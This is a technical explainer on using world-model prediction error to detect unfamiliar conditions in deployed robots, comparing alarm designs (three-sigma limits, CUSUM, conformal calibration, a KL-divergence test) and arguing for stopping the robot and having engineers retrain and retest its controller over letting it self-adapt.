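# World-model prediction error in deployed robots: detecting unfamiliar conditions and the risks of self-adaptation

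## World models, deployed controllers and distribution shift

A world model is a learned model that predicts what a robot will observe next, given its recent observations and a chosen action. Engineers mostly use one to train a robot's controller and then stop using it. It can also keep running after the robot is deployed, so that a monitor can compare each prediction with the next sensor readings. The difference is the prediction error, and a large error suggests that something has changed since training. Researchers disagree about how to respond when this happens.

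Domberg and Schildbach (2026) give a typical case in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. They trained a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, for 25 million training steps to walk at a commanded speed in a commanded direction. Then, while it was walking, they slowed the three motors in its right hind leg to a third of their former speed. The robot had never trained with a weak leg, and it began to trip and occasionally fall.

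### Controllers and why their parameters stay fixed

A controller, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy, is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. For a walking robot, the observations are readings such as joint angles and body speed, and the actions are motor commands. A learned controller is a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. A program scores every step with a number, called the reward, and training shifts the parameters toward actions that bring more reward over time. The scoring rule can be simple. For example, Domberg and Schildbach rewarded a one-tenth-scale model car for forward speed and penalised it for hitting the edge of the track. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a network that has already been trained.

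Most learned controllers are deployed with their parameters frozen. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, as Domberg and Schildbach concede, and on a real machine each of those mistakes can break something. A network that trains on new data may also lose skills it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Finally, the tests engineers run before release apply only to the parameters they tested.

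Developers usually try to make up for this by varying the simulation at random during training, or by collecting more data, so that the controller meets many conditions in advance. That helps, but sooner or later a robot will run into something nobody thought to include. A change that makes operating conditions differ from those in the training data is called distribution shift, and an observation unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. Control engineers have an older family of methods, adaptive control, that adjusts parameters during operation, but it requires a physical model worked out by hand, which confines it to fairly simple systems.

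### One step of a recurrent world model

The idea of training a controller against a learned model instead of the real environment is decades old. It became practical for complicated observations in 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game. The world model in the ANYmal case is DreamerV3, a later design. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. DreamerV3's core is five small equations, in which "~" means "drawn at random from" and "|" means "given".

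```
Recurrent memory     hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
Latent prediction    ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
Encoder              zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
Decoder              x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
Reward predictor     r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
```

Suppose the robot has just sent the command aₜ₋₁ to its motors. The recurrent memory hₜ combines that command with the previous memory and the previous latent state, a latent state being the compact internal code in which the model represents an observation. From hₜ alone, before any new sensor reading has come in, the model predicts the next latent state, ẑₜ. Then the reading xₜ arrives, and the encoder turns it, together with the memory, into the actual latent state zₜ. The decoder converts latent states back into observations, and the reward predictor estimates the reward. (DreamerV3 has one further output, a prediction of whether the episode will continue.)

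The decoder reconstructs a reading that the encoder has already processed when it receives zₜ, and predicts a reading when it receives ẑₜ. A monitor needs the prediction, because only its error measures how well the model anticipated the future. The model can also run many steps ahead without sensor input by feeding its predicted latent states back into the memory, along with further actions.

Training adjusts all these networks together. Part of the objective penalises poor reconstructions of observations and rewards, and the rest penalises the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder then produced. An encoder that gives every observation the same code would make prediction easy but useless, so a low error in the latent space does not, on its own, show that a model has learned anything. To guard against this, Hafner and colleagues give the term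 that pushes the encoder toward predictable codes a tenth of the weight of the others. They also switch the latent terms off whenever these fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training concentrates on reconstruction again.

Some world models have no decoder, so their only prediction error is the error in latent space. One example is Yann LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts only in latent space to avoid modelling unpredictable noise in the environment, according to the survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*.

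### Training in imagination, or planning

Dreamer's policy, which Hafner and colleagues call the actor, learns from imagined trajectories. Each one starts from the latent state of a real, recorded observation. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow after the sixteenth step. Training then makes the actor favour actions with a higher return, which is the sum of future rewards with each step counting 0.997 times as much as the step before it. On the model car, whose controller runs at 20 steps a second, 16 steps cover less than a second of driving, but a reward some 17 seconds away still counts for more than a third as much as an immediate one, so training depends heavily on the critic's estimate. The main attraction of imagined steps is that they save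 time and wear on the robot, though they require computation. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from recorded data alone.

Once deployed, the actor chooses actions directly from the current latent state, without looking ahead. The robot still needs the encoder and recurrent memory, because the actor reads their output, but it doesn't need the parts of the world model that make predictions, and developers usually discard them. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) propose keeping the whole world model running as a monitor. They assume that, because the world model and the policy learned from the same data, the policy is probably also in unfamiliar conditions when the model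 predicts badly.

Model predictive control uses a world model differently. A planning program generates many candidate sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and scores the predicted results. It sends the start of the best sequence to the motors, then plans again from the next observation. TD-MPC2 is a well-known system of this kind. *DreamerNav*, a 2025 paper on indoor navigation, names it and DreamerV3 as the two leading approaches to world models.

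A planner selects actions by their predicted results, so a bad prediction can lead directly to a bad action. A Dreamer actor chooses actions without using the predictions, so the robot may still walk well when they are wrong. Correcting a planner's model improves its behaviour at the next planning step, whereas a Dreamer actor must first retrain inside the corrected model. Until it does, the correction may even do some harm, because a changed encoder gives the actor codes it never trained on.

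### What can shift, and for how long

A change in appearance, such as evening light or a scratched lens, alters the sensor readings but not the physics. The old actions would still work, but the encoder may turn the new images into a latent state that does not correspond to any real situation. A robot that reads only its joint angles would not detect the change.

A change in dynamics alters how the surroundings respond to an action. Domberg and Schildbach pulled socks over the rear wheels of their model car to reduce its grip, and the car began to slip and occasionally spin in corners.

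The weakened hind leg is a change in the robot's own body, but in the equations it looks much like a slippery floor, since in both cases a familiar command has an unfamiliar result. The world model receives only the command, aₜ, not the movement the motor actually delivered. When a fault makes the executed action differ from the commanded one (an actuation shift), the model therefore starts from a wrong input. What it has learned about how bodies move may still be accurate, and if a program could work out which action the motor really performed, the old model might predict correctly again. This correction would not work for socks on the wheels, because they change how the robot moves even when the motors carry out the command.

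A change of task alters what counts as success. Domberg and Schildbach suggest, as future work, rewarding the model car for drifting on purpose. The car and the track would behave as before, so the world model would predict observations as well as it did and only its reward predictions would be wrong. A monitor could detect this error only if the robot can measure its reward during deployment, which is not guaranteed outside the laboratory.

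Changes also differ in how widely their effects spread. In their 2025 experiments, Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure and tripled the gear ratio of a simulated robot arm's elbow. Global changes, such as the increase in gravity, often produced small prediction errors across many observed variables. The elbow change produced a large error in the elbow's rotational speed and little or none in neighbouring parts of the arm, although the ball in the arm's grip started bouncing against the fingertip sensors.

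How long a disturbance lasts matters as much as what kind it is. The same researchers hit a flying 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The prediction error rose sharply, then returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had rebalanced. Retraining on the data from that moment would have fitted the controller to a disturbance that had already ended.

Aircraft engineers had drawn this distinction long before. In work for NASA during 1975, Bueno, Chow and colleagues used a simplified model of the F-8 jet to compare "jumps", which are one-off changes to the aircraft's state or to a sensor reading, with "steps", which are changes that last (*A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control*). The prediction errors died away after a jump and mostly persisted after a step. However, a lasting fault in the sensor for angle of attack, the angle at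 which the wing meets the air, produced errors that began to shrink as soon as they appeared, even though the fault remained. A recurrent world model might well have the same problem, since it also incorporates every faulty reading into its memory.

### Two precursors

Engineers have used prediction errors to find faults since at least 1971, when Mehra and Peschon published *An Innovations Approach to Fault Detection in Dynamic Systems*. Their predictor was a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the state of a system from noisy measurements and a linear model of how the system moves. The filter's prediction error, called the innovation, is the measured output minus the predicted output, εₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ. In *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, Willsky (1984) explains that engineers design the filter as if no change will occur. While that holds, the innovations stay small, and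 a departure from this behaviour indicates a failure.

Mehra and Peschon proposed several statistical tests for such departures. A chi-squared test checks whether the innovations are larger than noise would explain. A whiteness test checks whether they are correlated over time. They should be uncorrelated if the model is right, so this test can detect a model whose errors are small but always in the same direction.

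The approach is still in use. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) treats a fault in a linear system as an extra term added to the innovation. The size of that term depends on both the fault and the system's past inputs, so a robot's weak motor may not affect the innovation if the motor has had no work to do. A Kalman filter can compute how large its errors should be because the engineer specifies the noise levels in advance. A learned world model can cover systems that nobody knows how to describe with equations, but engineers have to measure its normal error in operation.

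Willsky also described a bank of filters running side by side, each built on a different hypothesis about the system, where the filter with the smallest errors indicates the most likely hypothesis. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) brought a related scheme to reinforcement learning. The program keeps a separate predictor and policy for each environment. When none of the predictors is accurate enough, it creates a new pair and trains both from scratch, using only data from after the change. The set of pairs can therefore grow, unlike a fixed bank of filters, and the older pairs retain what was learned earlier. The drawback, as Domberg and Schildbach point out, is that every new situation requires a full course of training.

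### Four responses to an alarm

Switching to a stored policy works only if a suitable one exists. Researchers have proposed four responses for a robot that has only one controller and whose prediction error has set off an alarm.

- In their 2025 paper, Domberg and Schildbach suggest measures such as an emergency stop, which leaves any change to the controller in human hands.
- In 2026 Domberg and Schildbach went further and had the robot fine-tune its own world model and policy, with no person approving the change.
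- The developers of AdaJEPA, a method of test-time adaptation, favour small parameter updates made during operation from the data that operation produces.
- The developers of ACTUS, a method for actuation shift, leave the parameters as they are and correct for the fault.

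## How prediction error is turned into an alarm

All four responses need an alarm that goes off soon after conditions change and rarely at any other time. The simplest design averages the world model's prediction errors over a short stretch and compares the average with a limit. In their 2025 paper, Domberg and Schildbach built the averaging part for DreamerV3 but left open the harder part, choosing the limit.

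### Predict, wait, compare

At every time step the monitor runs an imagined trajectory of n = 16 steps from the robot's current latent state, as in training, and records the observations and rewards that the model predicts. Then the monitor waits. Once 16 real steps have passed, it has the true observations and rewards, and it averages the absolute differences:

```
Observation error   e_obs(t) = (1/n) · Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|     i = 1, …, n
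Reward error        e_rew(t) = (1/n) · Σ |r̂ₜ₊ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ|     i = 1, …, n
```

The first formula gives one number per sensor variable. In their 2026 system, Domberg and Schildbach then average these numbers over all the variables and look 15 steps ahead instead of 16.

The forecast uses imagined actions. If the real robot stumbles and the actor reacts, its commands will differ from those in the forecast, so the error reflects both the change in physics and the change in behaviour it caused. Averaging the error over a 16-step window also makes it harder to identify when the change happened. After a motor fails, the error usually climbs over 16 steps instead of jumping, because the first window to include the failure holds 15 normal steps and only one abnormal step.

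A shorter forecast would react faster, but it can miss slow changes. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) compared forecasts of 1, 10 and 20 steps on seven simulated tasks. Longer forecasts were much better at catching a sensor that drifted slowly. For a sensor that went dead, one step worked best. Longer forecasts blurred the score and delayed detection by about the length of the forecast, without reducing false alarms. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark built on cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules), a DreamerV3-style model had a one-step error of 0.12 under the rules it trained on and only 0.15 under changed rules. Its error grew about fourfold by the sixteenth step. A long forecast therefore enlarges the signal, though it presumably enlarges the normal error too.

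The monitor tracks both reward and observations because neither is sufficient alone. Rewards may be rare or late, so their error can stay normal for a long time after a fault. Observation error is available at every step, but it can't be used to tell whether a change matters for the task. The 2026 system treats an abnormal value of either error as a change. This helps in cases like the model car with socks on its wheels, where reward fell by around 20% but the averaged observation error hardly changed. The error in the car's predicted rate of turn spiked, but the averaging hid the spike.

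### Four disturbances

Domberg and Schildbach tried the method on three simulated tasks and a real quadcopter. In one simulated task, which uses a walking figure called Walker, the smoothed observation error stayed at or below 2 for the first 500 steps, and there was no notable reward error. When gravity rose by 50%, Walker dropped to its knees and repeatedly tripped while trying to get up. The observation error rose with every fall, and the reward error also rose clearly. Some predictions became inaccurate, such as the height of the torso, while others, such as the horizontal position of the right foot, stayed accurate.

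The robot arm's task was to pick up a ball and hold it at a target. At step 480, with the ball already in place, the gear ratio of the arm's elbow tripled. The smoothed observation error then rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, and the reward error rose sharply. But the observation error had already reached about 1.5 early in the run, while the arm was working normally and fetching the ball. A fixed limit low enough to catch the elbow fault would also have stopped the arm during an ordinary pick-up.

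The third experiment used only camera images. A simulated lunar lander was descending when a force pushed it up and to the right. The model's forecast showed it continuing its descent, and subtracting the forecast from the real images produced a heat map of where they differed. Over the next steps, the difference slowly shrank. By the last image, the lander had drifted so far right that the model, which had rarely or never been given images of it there, predicted that it would disappear.

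The quadcopter was flying around the corners of a one-metre square. In simulation, its observation error stayed below 0.25 except when the force struck, when it peaked above 0.5. On the real machine the error was larger and noisier throughout, partly because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one, but the blow from the broomstick still produced a clear peak. The reward error rose slightly in simulation and fell slightly in reality. The task gave small rewards for approaching a corner and a large one for passing it, so the effect of a blow on the reward error depended on where the quadcopter was. A monitor that tracked only the reward error could have missed the blow.

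In these experiments, several quite different disturbances visibly changed the prediction error. The results don't show how well an alarm would work, because the 2025 paper gives neither a threshold nor a false-alarm rate. Domberg and Schildbach also report that some other changes they tried were indistinguishable from noise in the averaged error.

### What a three-sigma limit costs

The 2026 system keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of each error. When an error is more than three standard deviations from its mean, the system treats this as a change and starts fine-tuning. Factories have used this three-sigma limit since the 1920s, but a factory inspector takes far fewer measurements than a robot does.

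If the errors are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, each has a 0.00135 chance of landing above the upper limit, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software maker SigmaXL. At the model car's 20 steps a second, a monitor makes 72,000 checks an hour. It would therefore raise about 97 false alarms an hour, or one every 37 seconds on average, when nothing is wrong with the car. Applying the same rule to the reward error could double the number of false alarms.

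Raising the limit reduces false alarms. To get one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the limit would have to be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, assuming the errors still follow a Gaussian curve that far out. They probably don't, because an average of absolute differences cannot fall below zero but can go very high, so large values are likely to be more common than the curve predicts.

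The errors aren't independent either. With a 15-step forecast, the windows behind two successive errors share 14 of their 15 real observations, so if one error is unusually high, the next will almost certainly be high too. The expected number of crossings doesn't change, since each check still has the same 0.135% chance, but the crossings arrive in bunches. Non-overlapping windows would number 4,800 an hour and produce about six crossings, which is a better estimate of how many separate false alarms an operator would face. This still treats neighbouring windows as unrelated, although a car meets the same difficult corner on every lap.

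A rolling baseline adds further problems. Correlated errors vary less over a short window than over an hour of driving, so the standard deviation is too small and the limit too low. A fault that develops slowly enough raises the mean as it grows, so the error may never cross the limit.

### Adding up evidence

One remedy is a persistence rule, which ignores a crossing unless it lasts. Requiring only two crossings in a row does little, because the windows overlap and the two are nearly the same event. If errors were independent, two in a row would happen by chance only about once in seven and a half hours on the car. To help much, the rule has to wait for longer than the 15 steps of a window, or three quarters of a second. A wait that long would also let a monitor ignore a passing knock like the one from the broomstick, but it would delay the alarm and may leave a car heading for a wall too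 little time to react.

A persistence rule still misses a small, lasting rise that stays below the limit. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, can catch one:

```
gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)        alarm when gₜ > h
```

Here eₜ is the latest error, ν is its normal mean, and k is a small allowance. Each error above ν + k adds to the running total and each one below subtracts from it, but the total never falls below zero. In normal operation the total keeps returning to zero. If the mean error rises by more than k and stays there, the total grows until it passes h.

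A cumulative sum can detect a lasting rise in error much sooner than a single limit. Suppose the mean error rises by one standard deviation and stays there. A three-sigma limit detects the rise after 44 checks on average, because only 2.3% of the new errors exceed the limit. A cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard deviations, needs about 10.4 checks by SigmaXL's calculation and gives slightly fewer false alarms. The difference widens when fewer false alarms are allowed. If each method is set to give one false alarm in eight hours at 20 checks a second, the single limit takes about six minutes to detect the rise. A cumulative sum with h near 11.4 takes just over a second, according to a standard approximation.

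All these figures also assume that errors are independent. A cumulative sum over overlapping windows counts the same bad moment up to 15 times, so engineers have to either use one-step errors or set h from recordings of normal operation.

Danesh and Fern combined the test with a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which predicts a range of possible sensor readings from earlier ones. They trained five such networks, drew eight predictions from each, and fed the average distance between the predictions and the true reading into a cumulative sum. Because falls are easy to detect, they chose disturbances too mild to make the simulated robots fall over at once. RIQN raised the alarm within about three to seven steps on average. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a disturbed moment above a normal one, was between 0.78 and 0.87 for changes in dynamics and mostly above 0.97 for sensor faults.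 However, it also flagged roughly 10% of normal steps, which at 20 steps a second would be 7,200 false alarms an hour. Danesh and Fern considered this rate far too high for practical use and called for an improvement of orders of magnitude.

Later detectors often dropped the cumulative sum and judged each moment by its own score. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) criticise this practice in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* because it discards the history of scores. But a cumulative sum still depends on the quality of the scores it adds up. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors against nine kinds of disturbance on a simulated lunar lander. They expected their cumulative-sum detector to do best on lasting changes, but its average AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing. A likely reason is that its score tended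 to rise even during an ordinary landing, and a sum with a fixed reference mean counts that rise as evidence of a fault.

A prediction-error detector, an ensemble of models that receives both the state and the action, had the best AUROC in the same benchmark, 0.874. Yet its alarm came an average of 271.9 steps after the disturbance, counting runs with no alarm as 334, the maximum. Mittag and colleagues had set its limit at the highest error seen in normal validation data. Most errors after a disturbance were larger than normal errors at the same point in the flight, which is what AUROC measures, but they stayed below that limit. A detector that summarised recent readings with simple statistics scored 0.839 and raised its alarm after 49.2 steps. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *DEEDEE* that two simple statistics per sensor, with no model of the dynamics, match or beat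 more elaborate detectors. So a world model isn't always the simplest way to get an alarm, but a Dreamer robot has the advantage of already having one.

### Limits learned from normal runs

The arm that fetched the ball had a large error at one stage of its task and a small one at another, and both were normal. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, therefore uses a limit that changes during the task. It calculates the mean score μₜ and typical spread σₜ at each time step from a set of successful runs, and sets the limit at δₜ = μₜ + q·σₜ. To choose q, it finds the largest deviation in each successful run, measured in units of σₜ, and picks a value that only a chosen share α of the runs exceed. An error of 1.5 could then be acceptable during the pick-up, while an error of 1.0 set off the alarm during the hold. The method works only if the task follows roughly the same timing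 every time, so it suits a factory arm better than a walking robot.

Choosing q this way is a form of conformal prediction, which sets limits from the ranking of past scores and does not assume that they follow a Gaussian distribution. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, applied it to a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre under a technician's remote control. They smoothed the score over 50 readings and kept only the highest value from each run. This avoids the problem of overlapping windows, because the method requires only that whole runs be interchangeable, even though time steps within a run depend on one another. If the runs are interchangeable, the share of normal runs with a false alarm is at most α.

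The guarantee now covers the false-alarm rate per run, which is easier for an operator to interpret than a rate per check. Runs lasted from 18 seconds to three minutes. Ward and colleagues calibrated on seven normal runs at a time with α at 15%, so the method allowed about one false alarm in every seven normal runs. With seven calibration runs, the lowest possible α is one in eight. Guaranteeing one false alarm per thousand runs would take at least 999 normal runs, all under the conditions the robot will meet later. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that lighting changes and worn parts undermine the guarantee by changing those conditions.

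With these limits, prediction error classified 87.9% of test runs correctly. The model's uncertainty, meaning the spread of its predictions before the next reading arrived, did a little better at 92.0%. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match the outcome by luck even in an unfamiliar situation. But with only 16 test runs, the difference is less than one run.

### A test with no threshold to choose

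Every method described so far needs someone to choose a number. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that choosing it well requires some idea of how large the coming change will be, which nobody can have for an unforeseen change. Their test instead compares quantities inside the world model with each other.

The test uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL[P ‖ Q], which measures how poorly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P. It is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Here, P is the encoder's distribution over the current latent state, given the memory hₜ and the new image xₜ. The test compares P with three versions that lack some of this information. An empty memory is written h₀.

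```
Without the image     A = KL[ p(z | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(z | hₜ) ]
Without the history   C = KL[ p(z | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(z | h₀, xₜ) ]
Without either        B = KL[ p(z | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(z | h₀) ]

Normal operation      A ≤ B − C
```

A is the model's surprise, the gap between its prediction from history and its estimate after receiving the image. B − C is how much better the model does with the image alone than with no information. The test raises an alarm when A exceeds B − C. It raises no alarm when A + C ≤ B, meaning that the loss from removing the image plus the loss from removing the history is no more than the loss from removing both.

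Suppose a robot turns a key and the latent state has only two codes, "door open" and "door shut". These probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Probability of "door open" | Door opens as usual | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| History and image | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| History only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Image only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **A** | 0.01 | 2.84 |
| **B − C** | 0.54 | 0.54 |

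When the door opens, the model has already predicted it from the history, so A is close to zero. When the door stays shut, the model's confident prediction is wrong and A far exceeds B − C. An unfamiliar image can also trigger the alarm by lowering B − C, because C grows if the encoder cannot interpret the image without the history. Once B − C falls below zero, the alarm is certain, because A cannot be negative.

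The inequality depends on the model's memory being useful for prediction. If the memory were useless, predicting from it would be no better than predicting from an empty one. A would then equal B, C would be zero, and the two sides would be equal, so even a slight disturbance could break the inequality. Training prevents this by lowering A, which is part of what the model learns to minimise, while B stays large because a model with no information can only guess. Zollicoffer and colleagues tracked these quantities while a model trained on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. At first the test flagged everything as new. As the model learned to use its memory, C rose but A fell, and ordinary observations began to pass.

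This is a good argument but not a proof. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive the inequality only for an ideal model whose surprise is zero, and only if the image is informative. They accept that it can fail when nothing has changed, because KL divergences, unlike distances, don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality. The test removes the need to choose a threshold by hand, but the boundary still depends on what the model learned, so a robot with narrow training experience will raise alarms about things that were there all along.

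### How the test performed

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, from images on MiniGrid, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. Then they changed something and recorded 300 episodes without retraining the model. They compared the KL test with RIQN and with a pixel-error method. The pixel-error method decodes one image from the predicted latent state and another from the updated one, and raises an alarm when the average pixel difference exceeds a hand-tuned limit.

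The KL test's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment where they measured it. The rate for pixel error reached 4% in one game and was 3% or lower elsewhere. RIQN averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated bodies, even though they had tuned its settings for each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RIQN, because Danesh and Fern designed and tested it on 4 to 28 sensor values, not on images. A 1% limit is also loose for a robot. At 20 checks a second, it would allow 720 false alarms an hour, over seven times as many as the three-sigma rule in the Gaussian example.

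The next table gives the average delay in steps, followed by the AUROC, for a selection of the changes.

| Change | KL test | Pixel error | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari): cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01; ≥ 0.99 | 2.33; ≥ 0.99 | 2.87; 0.938 |
| Boxing (Atari): one arm stops working | 52.6; 0.708 | 22.5; 0.605 | 347.5; 0.505 |
| Walker: much longer thigh | ≤ 0.01; ≥ 0.99 | 7.16; 0.798 | 7.80; 0.715 |
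| Walker: mild sensor noise | 17.6; 0.573 | 50.9; 0.407 | 2.73; 0.883 |
| Walker: large rise in friction | 5.93; ≥ 0.99 | 1.98; 0.962 | 13.6; 0.722 |
| Humanoid: smaller rise in friction | 59.8; 0.748 | 17.3; 0.853 | 53.1; 0.549 |
| Quadruped: smaller rise in joint damping | 89.8; 0.512 | 49.1; 0.448 | 94.3; 0.426 |
| Quadruped: larger rise in joint damping | 112.9; 0.507 | 52.9; 0.415 | 103.0; 0.489 |

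The AUROC figures for the KL test use only A, the surprise, so they measure how well surprise separates normal from changed conditions. Only the delays and false-alarm rates are evidence of whether B − C is the right threshold.

A short detection delay can also be misleading. When the damping of a simulated cart and pole rose sharply, RIQN raised its alarm after 1.66 steps and the KL test after 25. But RIQN's AUROC in that test was 0.520, and it had flagged up to 68% of normal steps on the same task. A detector with that many false alarms will raise one within a step or two of any moment, whether or not conditions have changed.

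The KL test did best on changes that are obvious in a picture, such as missing cars or a leg of the wrong length. It was slower to detect changes in friction. On the humanoid it took almost 60 steps to detect the smaller increase, and pixel error was faster in all four friction tests. With damping, which makes joints resist movement, the KL test did about as well as guessing on the quadruped (AUROC 0.51), and doubling the added damping made no difference. The other two methods did no better. Added damping is probably the change in the benchmark closest to ANYmal's weakened hind leg.

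One plausible explanation is that the test uses only one-step predictions. Each new image corrects the model's memory, so a leg that moves slightly too slowly produces a series of small errors and never a large one. The discrepancy would build up in a 16-step forecast or a cumulative sum of A, but either would bring back the threshold that the test was meant to avoid.

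## The case for stopping the robot and having people make the change

Suppose the alarm is right and ANYmal's hind leg has weakened. The most cautious response is to put the robot into a safe state without changing its parameters. People then find out what happened and, if the controller has to change, train and test the new version away from the robot before installing it.

Release tests cover one set of parameters in one range of conditions. An alarm is evidence that the robot has left that range. If the robot then retrains itself, its parameters change too, and an untested controller runs in untested conditions, possibly with people nearby. If the robot stops instead, its task goes unfinished, but nobody has to rely on test results that no longer apply.

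An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. The leg may be slow because of a worn motor or a loose cable, and a technician can repair either. A robot that learned to walk with the fault would keep loading the damaged leg. Its world model would also adapt to the fault, so the prediction error would fall and the alarm would stop while the motor kept wearing out.

Even when the controller is at fault, the best fix may be to change the training data. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues for building reliability around a learned policy. Some of the dissertation's methods monitor the robot for signs of failure. Another traces a policy's failures to the human demonstrations that influenced them most, so that engineers can remove or replace bad examples. This diagnosis takes more time than a robot has in the middle of a task.

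### From the alarm to a new release

The robot first needs a fallback, which for a robot arm can be as simple as braking. A walking robot has to sit down, which requires a separate controller. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the general arrangement. A complicated controller does the work, and a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly takes over when the complicated one leaves safe bounds.

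*EWAM* (2026) describes a fallback for robot arms that world-model error can trigger directly. The program returns the arm to the nearest stable state in its memory if the error at any step exceeds a limit, the arm collides with something, or the gripper closes on nothing. The program also checks for imagined grasps, where the model predicts with at least 85% confidence that the gripper holds an object but the fingers measure less than 0.15 newtons of force.

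A person may then take over. Takeover can be human-gated, where an operator watches constantly and steps in when necessary, or robot-gated, where a monitor alerts the operator. A prediction-error alarm would be robot-gated, so the operator would not have to watch constantly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that one robot-gated method works only as well as the estimates behind it, and the same would be true of a prediction-error alarm.

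The handover to a human operator needs care. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes one for a robot hand with many joints. A display first shows the operator's pose beside the robot's so the operator can line them up. Over two seconds, the program then blends its last finger command into the operator's live command, because an instant switch would make the fingers jump. For training, it records the operator's commands rather than the blended ones, which would presumably teach the policy to imitate the handover.

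Handing control back to the robot can also go wrong. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) deals with robots that follow a plan written by a language model. After an operator fixes a problem by hand, the plan may no longer match the scene. For instance, the robot may still try to pick up a cup from the table after the operator has put it on the shelf.

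Developers then retrain the policy on the corrections, usually with a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Expert demonstrations alone rarely include the situations that a policy's own mistakes lead to. DAgger lets the policy act, collects the expert's actions in the situations the policy reaches, adds them to the earlier data and retrains. The robot-hand developers start every round from the same original checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, and train for 30,000 update steps on a mixture of new corrections and older data. Reusing the original checkpoint and including older data should both limit catastrophic forgetting, and reusing the checkpoint also keeps a bad round from damaging all the later ones.

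Corrections of this kind suit robot arms better than legged robots, because no operator could steer ANYmal's twelve leg joints by hand at walking speed. Its engineers would more likely use the robot's logs to measure how slow the leg had become, slow the same motors by that amount in a simulator, and retrain there, where a fall does no damage. The logs therefore have to include commands and sensor readings from before and after the alarm.

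Engineers then run regression tests, repeating every test that the old version passed and adding new ones for the weak leg. Checking for rare failures takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls in fewer than one run in a thousand, they need about 3,000 runs without a fall. They can complete that many in a day in a simulator, but not in a laboratory with one robot.

Published results on real robots are much smaller. *Recova* (2026), a system for robot arms, raised its policy's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5% through DAgger retraining. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, operators took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. That is progress, but seven episodes without a takeover are compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 35%.

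Tests miss some problems, so a cautious developer installs the new version on a few robots first and keeps the old parameters for a rollback. The old controller's behaviour is known, but it still can't cope with the weak leg, so after a rollback the affected robot has to stay out of service. If engineers retrain the world model along with the policy, its normal prediction errors will change, so they have to set the alarm's limits again from new recordings.

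### Two systems that call in a person

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin have built two systems that come close to this cycle. The first, described in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), uses a world model and a policy trained on the same latent states. While the arm works, the program predicts 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and applies two checks. One measures how far the predicted states lie from those in the human demonstrations. The other uses a classifier to estimate whether the robot is heading for a failure.

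The classifier learns from the moments just before an operator took over, on the assumption that the operator saw trouble coming, so it doesn't need examples of actual failures. To reduce false alarms, the program alerts the operator to a likely failure only if five of the last ten states looked dangerous. The operator then watches and decides whether to take control. At the end of each round, the researchers retrain the world model, the policy and the classifier on all the data collected so far.

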